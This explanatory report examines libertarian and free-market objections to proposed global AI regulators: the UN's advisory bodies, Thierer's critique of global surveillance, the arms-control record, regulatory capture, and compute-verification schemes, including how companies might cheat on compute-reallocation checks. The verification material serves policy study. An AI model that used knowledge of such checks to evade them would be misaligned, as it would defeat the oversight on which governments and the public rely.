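# Libertarian think tanks' objections to global AI regulatory bodies

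## Which global AI bodies have been proposed, and who objects to them?

Since 2023, AI developers, scientists and United Nations officials have proposed various international bodies to oversee advanced artificial intelligence. The most modest would gather evidence and advise governments. Others would license and inspect the companies that build the strongest systems, and a few proposals point towards a global project that would be the only one allowed to build them.

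In the United States, some of the steadiest opposition to a global AI regulator comes from writers at free-market and libertarian research organisations. The most prominent are Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, several writers at the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, and Dean Ball, a commentator who has also worked in the White House. They argue that a global regulator would fail or end up serving powerful governments and firms, and that it would slow useful technology and threaten liberty. Here, a global AI regulator means an international body that can set and enforce binding rules for AI. This excludes forums where governments talk and panels that report on the evidence, though people on both sides sometimes argue as if these were regulators.

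### The proposals of 2023

The debate took off within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The letter contained no design for a world agency, but in an interview published a day later, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the journalist Kara Swisher that AI issues probably do need a "global regulatory body". Three months later, Thierer (2023) cited both the letter and the remark among the ideas he set out to rebut in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*.

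In April, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about AI companies' claims, and Anka Reuel, an AI researcher, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. They proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, with guidance and buy-in from governments, large technology companies, universities and the wider public. Marcus repeated this wording in Communications of the ACM. Marcus and Reuel worried mostly about near-term harms: cybercrime, a flood of misinformation before the 2024 American election, and the design of new toxins. They mentioned a risk to humanity only as something that others speculate about.

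Marcus and Reuel offered more than one model for how much power the proposed body would have. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and, as a softer option, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which The Decoder described as an agency that advises states. These institutions are very different, and most of the critics' objections would depend on which one the new body followed.

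Marcus recalled that before a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman told him privately that he supported an international agency, then surprised him by saying so to the senators. In his testimony, Altman proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to the Jamaica Observer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated*.

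Six days after the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published the fullest version of the proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Superintelligence usually means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The three wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build it. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems). The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system. It would locate large projects by tracking compute and energy use. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could then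 write it into law before any world agency existed.

OpenAI's proposal also included limits on regulation. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. OpenAI rejected an outright halt to superintelligence, partly because it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work anyway. Free-market critics make much the same complaint about surveillance, so they and OpenAI are closer on this point than the argument over an agency suggests.

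### Three kinds of body

The proposals separate most clearly by how much power each would create.

An advisory body studies AI or brings governments together, and governments are free to ignore its advice. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They presented it as a step the world could agree on immediately, and also as "a necessary condition for more serious regulation of AI in the future". The observatory would have no power over anyone, but opponents of regulation have reason to notice that its designers hoped stronger institutions would follow.

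A regulatory agency can tell developers what to do. Altman's licensing body and OpenAI's authority for superintelligence are both of this type. The comparison with the IAEA is loose, because the IAEA inspects under agreements with states and cannot itself punish a state that cheats, only report it to the UN Security Council. An authority that could hold back the deployment of a commercial product would have more direct power over companies than the IAEA has. Marcus and Reuel's agency falls somewhere between an adviser and a regulator, depending on which of their two models is used.

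The third kind is a monopoly, a single world authority that alone may build the strongest AI. OpenAI came close to proposing one when it suggested, as one option among several, that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of". That same spring, a Financial Times article, which Wright also reported, raised the idea of having an intergovernmental organisation take over some kinds of AI research to remove the profit motive. Neither arrangement would be a monopoly unless governments also banned everyone else from building the same thing, so the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence revived the subject.

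An objection to one of these bodies may not apply to the others. China or the United States might break binding rules, which is a serious problem for a regulator but not for a forum that issues none. Fear of unchecked power is a strong reason to oppose a world monopoly on superintelligence, but it hardly applies to a panel of scientists.

### What exists in December 2026

The only AI bodies that exist at the global level are advisory. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a company. The panel assesses evidence about the technology. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced in February 2026 that it had formed, as TheNigeriaLawyer reported from the AI summit in New Delhi. The Dialogue is a meeting open to all member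 states. At its launch in September 2025, Guterres promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI", as quoted in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington foreign-policy institute. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups then met in Geneva in July 2026 for two days of talks, which Kawamori (2026) previewed for the UN's news service in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*.

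The United States objected nonetheless. On 24 September 2025, the day before Guterres launched the Dialogue, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Axios, *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*, 2025). Most of his arguments, recorded in the United Nations transcript, also appear in libertarian writing. He said that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", and he listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that stand in the way of progress.

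According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the secretary-general's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, replied that people had misread Washington's scepticism and that an inclusive global process had room for American leadership. Gill has a fair point, because the Dialogue is designed to leave regulation to sovereign states. He took a similar position in February 2026, when he told Devex that the task was to connect the people involved without pretending that one-size-fits-all AI governance is possible. He also said that national legislation is "sometimes" missing, which suggests that he sees national law as the normal place for binding rules.

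Kratsios was attacking a regulator while the UN was launching a forum, but some governments did want global regulation. In the same Security Council debate, Panama's foreign minister said the world urgently needs an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold over everyone else. China backed a central role for the UN and promoted its own plan for a global AI cooperation organisation. CSIS judged that the United States was alone in pushing back, which is nearly right, though Russia's delegate also doubted that the Security Council, which he thought had too many Western members, was the right place to discuss AI in general.

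American policy has not softened since. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI and added that governance "must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In a statement on military AI submitted to the UN's disarmament office, the US government also called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". But the administration has made exceptions. Digital Watch noted that President Trump, speaking to the General Assembly the day before Kratsios's earlier speech, announced an AI-based system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said that the UN could play a constructive part.

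Guterres has meanwhile asked for something stronger than a dialogue. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put "independent, credible oversight" in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. He did not say what would happen to a company or country that fails the tests, and whether the framework amounts to a regulator depends on that. Guterres will not settle the question himself,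 since he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted.

The Paris Call, also from November 2026, is a non-binding declaration that creates no regulator. In September 2026, the American government showed its preference for self-regulation when Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

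### The critics

The Reason Foundation, the libertarian organisation behind the magazine *Reason*, published one of the direct replies to Marcus and Reuel. *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* likened their article to Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal* and warned that an empowered government could monitor how people use AI and punish anyone who used it for unapproved purposes. A neutral non-profit would not necessarily have such powers, so the disagreement is partly about what the agency would become.

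Three other organisations supply most of the arguments. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that the industrialist Charles Koch helped found in the 1970s, describes its principles as libertarian. The Mercatus Center, at George Mason University in Virginia, calls itself a source of market-oriented ideas. R Street, also in Washington and founded in 2012, says it promotes free markets and "limited, effective government". All three are nonprofits that depend on private donations. Cato's come largely from individuals, while R Street's come from foundations, companies and individuals. Foundations connected with Koch have been major donors to Mercatus.

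"Libertarian" is therefore a convenient but inexact label for the group. Cato and Reason call themselves libertarian, but the word does not appear in the mission descriptions of Mercatus, R Street or the Foundation for American Innovation, the technology-policy group where Ball now works.

The same people have moved between these think tanks. Thierer, for example, directed telecommunications studies at Cato early in his career and was later a senior research fellow at Mercatus, where he wrote *Permissionless Innovation* and *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, according to a biographical note. By June 2023 he was writing for R Street, and that September Brookings (2023) listed him as a resident senior fellow at R Street on a panel with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety.

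At least one of the critics, Ball, helped write the US policy that now conflicts with the UN's plans. He left a research fellowship at Mercatus in 2025 for the office that Kratsios directs, and became the main staff writer of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. He moved to the Foundation for American Innovation in August, a month before Kratsios addressed the Security Council. The plan recommends that American officials use their place in international bodies to press for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. According to Digital Watch, US diplomats described their position in nearly the same terms after Kratsios's speech.

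OpenAI made the best-known proposal for a global regulator, and the free-market organisations opposed it, so these writers do not simply speak for the AI industry. Their explanation for why a company would ask to be regulated is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms or governments it should oversee.

Thierer's default rule is permissionless innovation, which lets people develop and use a new technology unless someone shows it to be harmful. The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, restricting a technology until its developers show that it is safe. Instead of a world agency, Thierer favours soft law, meaning standards, codes and norms that guide conduct but are not legally binding, and polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies share the work with no single authority above them. He does not oppose international cooperation. In his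 2023 study, he describes continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies as the most important strategy against global AI risks, which suggests he could accept much of what the UN has built so far.

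## Why does Adam Thierer think a global AI regulator would fail?

Thierer's June 2023 study for R Street is the most detailed free-market case against a global AI regulator. He thinks worldwide control is impractical and could create a bigger danger than the one it addresses. He found most proposals for a global regulator short on detail, so he focused on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had given specifics.

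### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in 2019. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their common problems, and a small number of people want to cause destruction. One of Bostrom's examples is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of global output that lasts more than a decade.

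From Bostrom's paper, Thierer takes five mechanisms for controlling dangerous technology. He accepts more of them than his conclusion suggests.

| Bostrom's mechanism | Thierer's response |
|---|---|
| Stop dangerous information from spreading | Distrusts it, because treaties could restrict too much communication and knowledge |
| Restrict access to materials, instruments and infrastructure | Sees some merit for weapons, and accepts narrow export controls |
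| Deter wrongdoers by raising their chance of getting caught | Sees some merit for weapons |
| Take more care and assess risks better | Sees some merit, and wants developers and professional bodies to do much of the work |
| Set up surveillance and enforcement that can stop destructive acts in advance | Rejects it as unworkable and dangerous |

Thierer describes Bostrom as willing to accept the massive downsides of surveillance and global governance to save humanity, but Bostrom's position was more conditional. He left open whether the hypothesis is true and argued that, if it is, the world has a strong reason to want both. Someone could reject worldwide surveillance and still support inspections of a few hundred data centres, which is closer to what most advocates of an AI agency want.

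### Rivalry, code and surveillance

Thierer starts from rivalry between states, writing that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries are advancing, openly or in secret. He points to government spending at the time the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. American agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in fiscal 2022, 13% more than a year earlier, and Britain had just announced £900 million for computing, including a supercomputer able to run large AI models. Russia, the United States, Britain, Israel and Australia had also all opposed an outright ban on "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. States that refuse to give up such a widely feared weapon are unlikely to abandon a technology that also promises economic growth.

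Thierer thinks even willing governments would struggle to monitor AI. Borrowing a contrast from a Brookings scholar, he says that data and computing power are easy to get and have many harmless uses, while uranium and centrifuges are rare, hard to handle and have few uses outside nuclear programs. He adds that people can do AI research at home on ordinary consumer hardware. He also argues that strict rules in one country push developers to take their work to whichever country treats it best, which he calls "innovation arbitrage."

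Thierer worries most that a regulator would try to close these gaps by watching everybody. Because the same science has good and bad uses, inspectors could not watch only the bad projects and would have to follow researchers in real time. He doubts that the UN could persuade every national leader to accept such a "worldwide panopticon", or that anyone could extend it to every place where risky research might happen. Scientists who feared for their trade secrets would drop useful projects, including the protective technologies that Bostrom wants to speed up. Thierer also quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok's warning that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk", since a surveillance system that worked would give governments the means to control communication and movement.

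Thierer also warns that a freeze on AI can lead to what he calls risk substitution, in which one bad outcome replaces another for the same people. A country that stopped developing AI for defence might avoid an accident but then lose to an enemy that had carried on. He expects frustrated governments to act alone when collective enforcement fails. His example is Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and was probably the joint work of the United States and Israel. He fears that governments could copy it to attack a rival's AI programme, and that such attacks could escalate. The fear is reasonable, but it also supports the case for a regulator that both sides trust, since states resort to sabotage partly because they lack one.

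### The arms-control record

Much of Thierer's evidence comes from weapons treaties. The worst case is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and immediately began to violate, secretly developing biological weapons on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq also ignored it. The convention had no inspectors, and Thierer himself notes that it lacks any real enforcement mechanism. Governments later negotiated a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Soviet case shows that a great power will cheat when nobody can check. That is a good reason to distrust an AI treaty based on promises, but much weaker evidence against one with inspectors.

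The 1997 landmine treaty better supports Thierer's argument. More than 30 countries refused to join, including the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas. The roughly 160 countries that joined have still destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover the companies that build nearly all of the strongest systems. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia, which fits Thierer's account of rivalry.

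His Libyan example is the weakest. In March 2023 the IAEA reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had disappeared from a site outside the Libyan government's control. Thierer presents the loss as proof that even routine nuclear monitoring often fails, and asks how anyone could then control algorithms. Within a day of the report, forces in eastern Libya said they had found the drums of uranium near the site, and later that month the IAEA told its members that most of the uranium was accounted for. Thierer's study, published in June, mentions neither statement. Natural uranium also can't be used in a bomb unless it is enriched, and the loss was discovered only because inspectors visited the site.

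Inspectors also found the traces of near-weapons-grade uranium in Iran that Thierer cites from early 2023, so detection worked there. But in June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which is close to the unilateral action he had warned about. An AI inspectorate could likewise be excellent at detecting violations without resolving how to enforce the rules.

Baker (2023) examined this record more systematically in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, published two months before Thierer's study. Thierer cites the paper in a footnote but does not discuss its findings. Baker compared the systems for verifying treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans. In each category, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had several.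 Under the IAEA's original agreements, which concentrated on sites that governments declared, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. After this came to light in 1991, the IAEA and its members drew up Additional Protocols, which let inspectors investigate suspicious sites elsewhere in a country.

Baker cautions that the stronger system is nearly untested, because hardly any state has tried to run a secret weapons programme under an Additional Protocol. The IAEA can also be slow. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. But the broader record is hard to reconcile with general failure. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none of them acquired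 one as a member. North Korea left the treaty before it acquired one.

Thierer concedes that international efforts helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote, but he adds that nobody can say how much of the success came from those efforts and how much from the enormous cost of making the weapons. Cost helps explain why so few countries have the bomb, but not why Washington and Moscow dismantled most of the weapons they had already paid for. The end of the Cold War is a more plausible explanation, though the treaties also gave each side a way to check that the other was disarming. Recent history is less encouraging, since Russia suspended its part in the last of these treaties, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

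Thierer closes with Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life could end before the year 2000 unless the world united under a single government with a monopoly of major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. Thierer leaves out a third possibility on Russell's list, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, but that did not happen either, so the prediction was wrong. Governments avoided nuclear war without a world state, but they did set up international controls after Russell's article, including the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test bans. His mistake therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Thierer suggests. It counts against a world monopoly on AI, but hardly at all against an agency with limited powers to inspect. Survival also does not show that the danger was small, as the Cuban missile crisis made clear.

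### Can anyone track compute?

Thierer expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because material costs would not hold back software. So far, he has been wrong about costs for the strongest systems. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A developer that large cannot work unnoticed, and it would need years to rebuild its data centres in a more lenient country.

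Most proposals for verification depend on this physical footprint. In the scheme that Baker considers, governments would declare where their advanced AI chips are, and inspectors would check that the chips were there and had not been tampered with. Each chip would contain a mechanism, such as a tamper-evident log of its activity, that let inspectors tell whether a developer had broken the rules on large training runs. Inspectors would visit data centres, not homes. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear materials.

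This would need a lot of preparation. Engineers would have to find ways to check chips without exposing a company's secrets, and governments would have to start with a modest system that they could strengthen later. It would also work only if ordinary commercial chips offered no way around the rules, a condition Baker mentions in passing.

Later work has made the design more detailed, but difficulties remain. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), tracking chips from the factory onwards appears more effective than searching for hidden data centres, because few plants can make chips. The paper also warns that access for international inspectors is politically difficult, and that tracking would become less effective if other ways of producing chips became viable. A later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation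 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. According to the draft, these checks would probably need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspections. It also cites the IAEA's existing use of round-the-clock surveillance. A libertarian may well dislike permanent cameras in a private company's building, but they would be far less intrusive than monitoring every scientist on earth.

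Thierer raised most of the problems that remain open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer hardware to future research. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, so it does not address his doubt that states would ever agree. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) examine how to check that a company has shifted its compute away from making AI more capable. Companies would log what each job was for and how many chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of this system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

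The newest evidence complicates proposals to regulate AI by the size of a training run. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's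 capabilities as well as its training compute.

An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips running for three months. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips over the same period, which far more organisations could own and a determined government could hide. As algorithms improve, a given capability requires fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch more and more sites to keep the same degree of control.

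Supporters of compute agreements noticed the problem at once. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was really bad news for most plans that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third of that, which is still a very large run.

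Nesov has identified that the disagreement depends on how much hardware dangerous AI needs. While it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can find it without watching the public, so the panopticon Thierer fears is unnecessary. If it ever needs only a few hundred, or ordinary consumer hardware, the choice becomes much closer to the one he described, between surveillance that most people would find intolerable and rules that anyone can evade. Thierer wrote in 2023 as though the world had already reached that point. It had not, and frontier AI still needs far more hardware than that, although the world is moving towards the situation he described.

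### What Thierer would build instead

Thierer devotes roughly the last third of his study to alternatives, beginning with constant communication. He admits that dialogue sounds like a cliché but thinks it builds trust and gives rivals a chance to change course, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow did. He also wants soft law from professional bodies that already write AI standards, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. His model is the internet, whose engineers worked by "running code and rough consensus", agreeing on enough to keep the network going and revising the rules as they learned.

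In Thierer's view, small coalitions of states would fill the gaps left by larger ones. His examples include the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and Digital Nations, a group of ten governments that share expertise voluntarily. He concedes that Digital Nations may be too small to matter much. He also accepts that export controls on chips will probably need broad multilateral support to work, which is in tension with his doubts about controlling compute at all.

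Developers have since moved some way towards the voluntary approach he favours. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One measure for these limits would be pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its internal systems. No treaty requires any of this, so a company can abandon it as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, and Thierer's own account of rivalry gives good reason to expect that some company will.

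Thierer's most surprising suggestion is a new AI body modelled on the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which "could help craft or even enforce voluntary best practices". It might audit algorithms and award seals of approval to developers who follow good practice. He mentions Marcus and Reuel's proposed agency, which the Reason Foundation had attacked, as one example. He leaves open how the body would form, who would belong to it and who would fund it.

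Thierer mistakenly classes the IAEA as a "quango", a quasi-autonomous nongovernmental organisation, which hides a tension in his argument. Governments created both the IAEA and the aviation body, and the IAEA, founded by treaty, inspects nuclear sites under legally binding agreements. His suggestion makes most sense if he means the IAEA's work on nuclear safety, where it writes standards that countries are mostly free to adopt or ignore. An AI body of that kind would fit his preference for soft law, but it would lack the inspection powers that make the IAEA attractive to people worried about superintelligence. If he does want it to "enforce" anything, it needs some power over developers who refuse to comply. Withholding a seal of approval would do little to stop a government or company that did not care about having one.

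In May 2025 Thierer applied similar arguments inside the United States, urging a House subcommittee to support a moratorium on state AI laws. He warned that a patchwork of state rules would hamper American developers as they competed with China. This position is compatible with his preference for polycentric governance internationally if he values freedom from binding rules, but it is harder to reconcile if he favors polycentric governance because different places can try different rules and learn from the results.

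## Would a global AI agency be captured, unaccountable and bad for innovation?

Free-market critics expect the largest AI companies or the most powerful governments to use a global AI regulator for their own ends, even if governments solve the problems of rivalry and verification. They also doubt that the public could correct the regulator afterwards.

### How companies capture a regulator

The capture argument comes from public choice economics, which treats officials, voters and lobbyists as people pursuing their own interests. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions of dollars to each of a few firms, so they pay lobbyists to get it. The cost is spread across many customers who each lose a few dollars, which is too little for most of them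 to study the rule. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline into the American market since its creation in 1938.

Later economists added that officials rely on companies for information about their industry, because the companies know the most about it. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* credits Thierer with applying this to AI by arguing that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading firms, which then help write their own rules.

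Regulation can favour large firms even if they never lobby for it. Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a startup that earns $10 million, but 0.002% for a company that earns $100 billion. The larger company may still come out ahead, because the law hurts its smaller rivals far more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The economics blog Knowledge Problem applied the idea to OpenAI, pointing out that a company has an incentive to recommend mandatory tests that it already runs. OpenAI's nonprofit status did not remove the incentive, since a nonprofit can want market share too.

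Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* describes AI regulation as a problem of "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which suited both Baptists who disapproved of drinking and bootleggers who sold alcohol when the shops were closed. Similarly, people who sincerely fear AI and companies that want fewer competitors can support the same licensing law. Such a law could therefore be captured by those companies even if the campaigners are sincere and the danger is real.

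### The licensing plans of 2023

Thierer applied this theory to AI in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Nine days later, Microsoft published a blueprint proposing mandatory safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a US agency with rules similar to banks' safeguards against fraud (Fortune, 2023). Thierer replied with a series of essays, including "Here Come the Code Cops".

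He set out the argument most clearly that June with Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, in an essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. They wrote that all agencies tend towards capture, and that single-industry regulators are most at risk because they and established firms share an interest in avoiding disruption. Companies that helped write the first AI rules could use them to burden competitors, especially open-source developers.

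Chilson and Thierer also argued that an AI agency would have no distinct expertise, because judging AI in a car takes different knowledge from judging AI in a hospital, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. They said a single agency covering every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" that replaced Congress. In *A Classical Liberal Framework for AI Regulation*, Ball similarly preferred existing law to a new AI agency.

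These two objections apply to different kinds of agency. A regulator for all AI would deal with banks, carmakers and game studios, whose conflicting interests would make it hard for one industry to dominate. A regulator for only the strongest models would have a clear speciality but deal constantly with the same few companies. OpenAI's proposed world authority is the narrower kind, so capture is the more serious worry.

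Some critics who are not libertarians also worry about licences. The AI researcher Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but recommended a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce standards. Reason reported that Altman called the accusation of capture a "transparently, intellectually dishonest response".

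### Does the argument apply to a global body?

Chilson and Thierer were writing about US federal policy and mentioned a global regulator only in passing, as does much of the free-market literature. Cato and Mercatus appear to have published little on global AI agencies specifically. Thierer's list of his AI work has more than a hundred entries from January 2023 to April 2025, but only a handful of titles concern global governance.

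Two people connected with these institutions have touched on the subject. Tyler Cowen, the faculty director of Mercatus, wrote in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that the United States had "no real choice" but to try to stay ahead of China and Russia. Thierer has used the line twice, but it is about rivalry between countries, not the capture of an agency. Matthew Mittelsteadt, who has worked at both Mercatus and Cato, published a paper in 2021 on verifying AI arms control.

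The capture argument therefore needs more support before it applies to a global body. OpenAI's proposal exempts companies below its threshold, so the startup in the example would pay nothing. For companies above the threshold, a $2 million compliance bill is tiny. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly 5,000 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The power to refuse or delay a licence matters much more. A delay can ruin a young company with one product, because it lacks the other income that a large company can rely on. The conditions of a licence could matter even more. If a licence required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could lawfully publish a powerful model for download, because its developer cannot recall the copies. That rule would favour companies that keep their models private, even if the people who wrote it cared only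 about safety.

Some evidence suggests that companies can gain influence inside a UN agency. At the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, some small countries have let private ship registries help staff their delegations. A global AI agency would also attract less press attention than a national one, and most of its members would lack the experts to question the companies' claims. But many of those countries have no large AI company to protect, which gives them a reason to resist the industry, though it is unclear whether they would succeed.

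### The companies change their minds

OpenAI and Microsoft's interest in licences did not grow with competition, which it should have done if they had wanted licences mainly to block competitors. In May 2025, Altman and Smith both urged senators to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described as a notable shift for Altman. By July 2026, Altman was asking for a "simple framework" led by the United States, and Smith was complaining to Fortune (2026) about "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

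The simplest explanation is that companies adjust to the government they face, asking for light regulation when they can get it and clear rules when officials start acting unpredictably. This counts against the idea of a fixed plan to build a licensing cartel, but it is compatible with capture, because a company can benefit from weak rules as well as from strict ones that hurt its competitors.

The argument resumed in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined American legislation for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training, and might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called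 the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Parts of the plan fit Sacks's accusation. Anthropic had already announced that it would embed outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a competitor that had not prepared. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would most slow a company whose models were already speeding up its research. But it would also stop competitors that were behind from using their newest models to catch up. Sacks may be right about Anthropic's interests, but that would not settle whether outside testing prevents accidents.

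### Capture by governments

Governments could also take control of a global agency. As evidence, Thierer complains in his 2023 study that the UN allowed North Korea to lead the Conference on Disarmament and Russia to head the Security Council during its war against Ukraine. Both posts rotate in alphabetical order, every four working weeks at the Conference and every month at the Council, and the holder mostly runs meetings. A similar arrangement might embarrass an AI agency, but it would not let the chair rewrite the agency's rules.

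Thierer's point about the veto is much stronger. China and Russia can each stop the Security Council from acting, as Russia did in February 2022 when the Council tried to condemn its invasion of Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France have the same power. If an AI agency could only report violations to the Council, as the IAEA does, Washington and Beijing could block any action against their own companies. At the Conference on Disarmament, any of the 65 members can block a decision, and the conference has not completed a treaty since the 1990s.

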